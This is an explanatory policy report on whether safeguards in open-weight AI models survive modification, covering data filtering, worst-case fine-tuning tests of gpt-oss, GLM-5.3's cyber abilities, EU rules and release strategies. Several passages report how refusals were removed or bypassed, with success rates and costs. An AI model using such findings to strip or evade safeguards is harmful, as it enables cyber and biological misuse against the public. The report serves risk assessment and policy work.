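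O'Brien and colleagues compared two chat models from another team, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts that contained examples of such answers. Their explanation is that being abusive takes no special knowledge, since a model that can write a friendly message about someone already has nearly all the language it needs to write a cruel one.

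Persuasion should be just as hard to filter out, because it relies on clear writing and an understanding of people, which a model can learn from almost any text. General coding skill poses a similar problem, because attacking a program often takes the same knowledge as protecting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This contradicts, for medicine, some researchers' worry that a model has to know about harmful material to refuse requests for it, though the worry may be justified for abusive language.

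Filtering is also difficult for very narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it didn't produce a durable safeguard. A model may be able to piece a narrow topic together from neighbouring ones, much as image models combine things they have only seen separately. A broader filter would prevent this but also make the model less useful to a vaccine laboratory, which would then have to supply the missing virology itself.

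## What can developers and regulators rely on when safeguards in the weights can be removed?

Nobody can guarantee that a safeguard in published weights will last, so it is safer to rely on measuring what the model can do without it. Before release, the developer removes the refusals, trains the modified model to be as dangerous as possible, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025 and found that the risk was small. It is harder to conclude that the risk is small for the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which can write working cyberattacks. EU law adds little protection after release, because almost nobody who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties.

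### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. Refusal rates don't measure what a model can do once further training removes its refusals. On one of OpenAI's tests, which asks about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it scored above OpenAI's approximate human-expert baseline of 20%.

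OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help with creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues first made a version that no longer refused. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for biology.

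| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
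| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which fits the view that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact. The extra training for cybersecurity made little difference. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, so they mostly lacked general skill at long tasks rather than knowledge of hacking. The researchers extrapolated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably get the attacker detected.

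OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### How long does a passed test stay valid?

A test like this can only give a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try to put back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not give the competing open-weight models equivalent training, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was.

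The comparison with existing models also goes out of date quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI found that Kimi K3, released in July, was better at exploiting software flaws. It then called GLM-5.3, released in August, the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. A developer who asks only whether a model is much more dangerous than the last one could approve every release in such a series, even as the total danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended judging the absolute risk too.

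Regulators can get some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do by watching closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a closed model crosses a danger threshold today, a regulator should therefore expect an open-weight model to cross it within about half a year.

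### GLM-5.3 with and without its safeguards

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners would get access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights three days early, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

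The journalists Baptista and Chen describe three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights, and modified versions of the model were online within days.

Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These scores are useful, but a worst-case test would also measure how far additional training could raise them.

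In September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) gives the detailed figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved none.

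These attacks also took little human effort. In one session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

The researchers then tried three methods of bypassing GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each in a simulated setting. The model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. The first method used only a misleading prompt, and it failed against Claude. The other two need a degree of control that Anthropic doesn't give Claude's users. So the 64% reflects weak refusal training, which a closed model could also have, and only the other two results follow from publishing the weights. When Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", they are criticising both the weak refusal training and the publication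 of the weights.

Changing the weights cut the model's refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without reducing its performance on science questions. This took about 2,200 chip-hours and cost $4,400, though Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is more than the $200 spent on the adapter that undid Llama 2's refusals in 2023, but a criminal group could still easily afford it.

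Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic's post ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 separately and agreed that it was unusually capable, but placed it about four months behind the best US models. On the benchmark where Anthropic found near parity with Mythos Preview, CAISI measured 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best US model.

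The two assessments are more consistent than they appear. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model announced four months earlier, in April, so a four-month gap would put the two near parity. Both assessments tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so they fairly compare the models' abilities but not what an ordinary user could get each model to do.

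### What EU law asks of developers and modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties if they meet transparency conditions. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

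Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The law firm Freshfields notes that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as a proxy for such a change.

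Among the ways to estimate compute in the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) is one based on hardware. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, the threshold is

2,100,000 / 3 = 700,000 chip-hours

or $1.4 million at $2 per hour. The table compares three modifications with this threshold, assuming similar chips used equally efficiently.

| Hypothetical modification of gpt-oss-120b | Chip-hours | Share of the threshold |
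| --- | --- | --- |
| A $200 adapter | 100 | 0.014% |
| An edit as expensive as Anthropic's on GLM-5.3 | 2,200 | 0.31% |
| An attack with $1 million of computing | 500,000 | 71% |

The last row is the most informative. Wallace and colleagues gave their worst-case attacker a seven-figure budget, and an attacker with a budget at the lower end of that range would still not count as a provider.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of the chips that trained gpt-oss, would take about 9,300 hours to reach even the lower threshold.

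The number of parameters trained doesn't matter under this rule. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning can take more compute than training all of a model's weights on ten examples, and removing a refusal direction needs no training. All three fall far below the threshold, so the rule treats a harmless change the same as one that removes every refusal.

The threshold is high for a good reason. A lower one could turn clinics that train medical adapters and hundreds of thousands of hobbyists into providers, and would still miss the edits that need the least compute. If regulators want to cover people who publish models without refusals, a rule based on what the modification does would work better than one based on how much compute it took. The EU's ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes already works this way for one kind of harm.

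For now, the EU depends heavily on what the original developer does before publishing the weights, since no decision made after that covers every copy.

### Government action in the United States and China

CAISI's tests give the US government an independent view of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each model's weights were released, when anyone could already have downloaded them. By publishing assessments at that point, CAISI can warn defenders and inform later policy, but it can't influence the release itself.

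The US government can restrict closed models with immediate effect. In June 2026, it imposed an export restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes as effectively a ban. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 soon afterwards. No such order can stop people from using copies of GLM-5.2 they have already downloaded, so strict rules for closed models alone could push users towards models that nobody can monitor.

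Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that some Chinese developers have begun to treat publishing the weights as a separate decision from launching the model. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who sees the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are becoming more sophisticated in managing open-weight risks.

### The case for open release

In October 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed about open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open US models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Both have money at stake; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

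Open weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Nearly all the evidence on how refusals work and fail comes from models that researchers could download. Z.ai makes a similar argument for computer security. It wants small teams and open-source developers to have the same defensive tools as the partners of a few large companies.

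The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the strongest argument that the added risk is tolerable. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected cyberattacks to accelerate rather than jump suddenly. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible change.

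Critical software vulnerabilities then came in a wave that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it, and he admits that "fine" may understate the turbulence ahead. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

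October's events are inconclusive. A rise in reported vulnerabilities could mean that attackers are finding more flaws, or that defenders are finding them first, and either group could be using closed models. One quiet month after a release is also weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt new tools.

### The case for staged release or holding back

In a staged release, a developer gives a limited group access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible.

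The best evidence for giving defenders early access comes from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Its partners had about four months before a comparable open-weight model existed, and in that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by the company's count. Z.ai's partners had only 11 days between the announcement and the release of the weights, which is enough time for some testing but not for repairing much of the world's software.

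Withholding a model gives defenders extra time only until another developer publishes a similar one, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Withholding also concentrates power, because the company decides who counts as a trusted defender. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be less likely to get access than a large bank, even though an attack on that program could affect millions of people.

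A capability threshold would limit these burdens to the models that justify them. OpenAI already applied an absolute threshold in its gpt-oss test, checking whether the modified model reached High capability. GLM-5.3 shows why the threshold has to apply to the modified model. It refused over 90% of openly harmful requests before tampering, so it would have looked fairly safe by that measure.

### The case for relying on hosted safeguards and society's defences

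A third approach is to accept that capable open-weight models will spread and rely on protections that don't depend on their weights. Companies can still guard the models they host, which tend to be the most capable. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. In Anthropic's tests, the methods that worked on GLM-5.3 did not get past Claude's safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models protect the public from misuse of the newest closed models for the few months until open-weight models catch up.

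After that, protection has to come from elsewhere. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents and recommend preparing society to absorb them, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Wallace and colleagues also call for investment in resilience to biological and cyber threats. A repaired program resists an attack whichever model wrote it, even a model that never had refusals. But somebody has to pay for the repairs and install them, and Lambert cites a report that October's wave had already strained the people who respond to cyberattacks.

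Most people can combine these approaches. Open release is easiest to defend for a model like gpt-oss, which stayed below a danger threshold even after its developer tried to push it over. For stronger models, much depends on how fast society can repair the damage. Software companies can often send out a fix within days, so delaying a release by a few months may help cybersecurity a lot. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute, so the case for withholding a model is much stronger if it could help a novice create a biological weapon.
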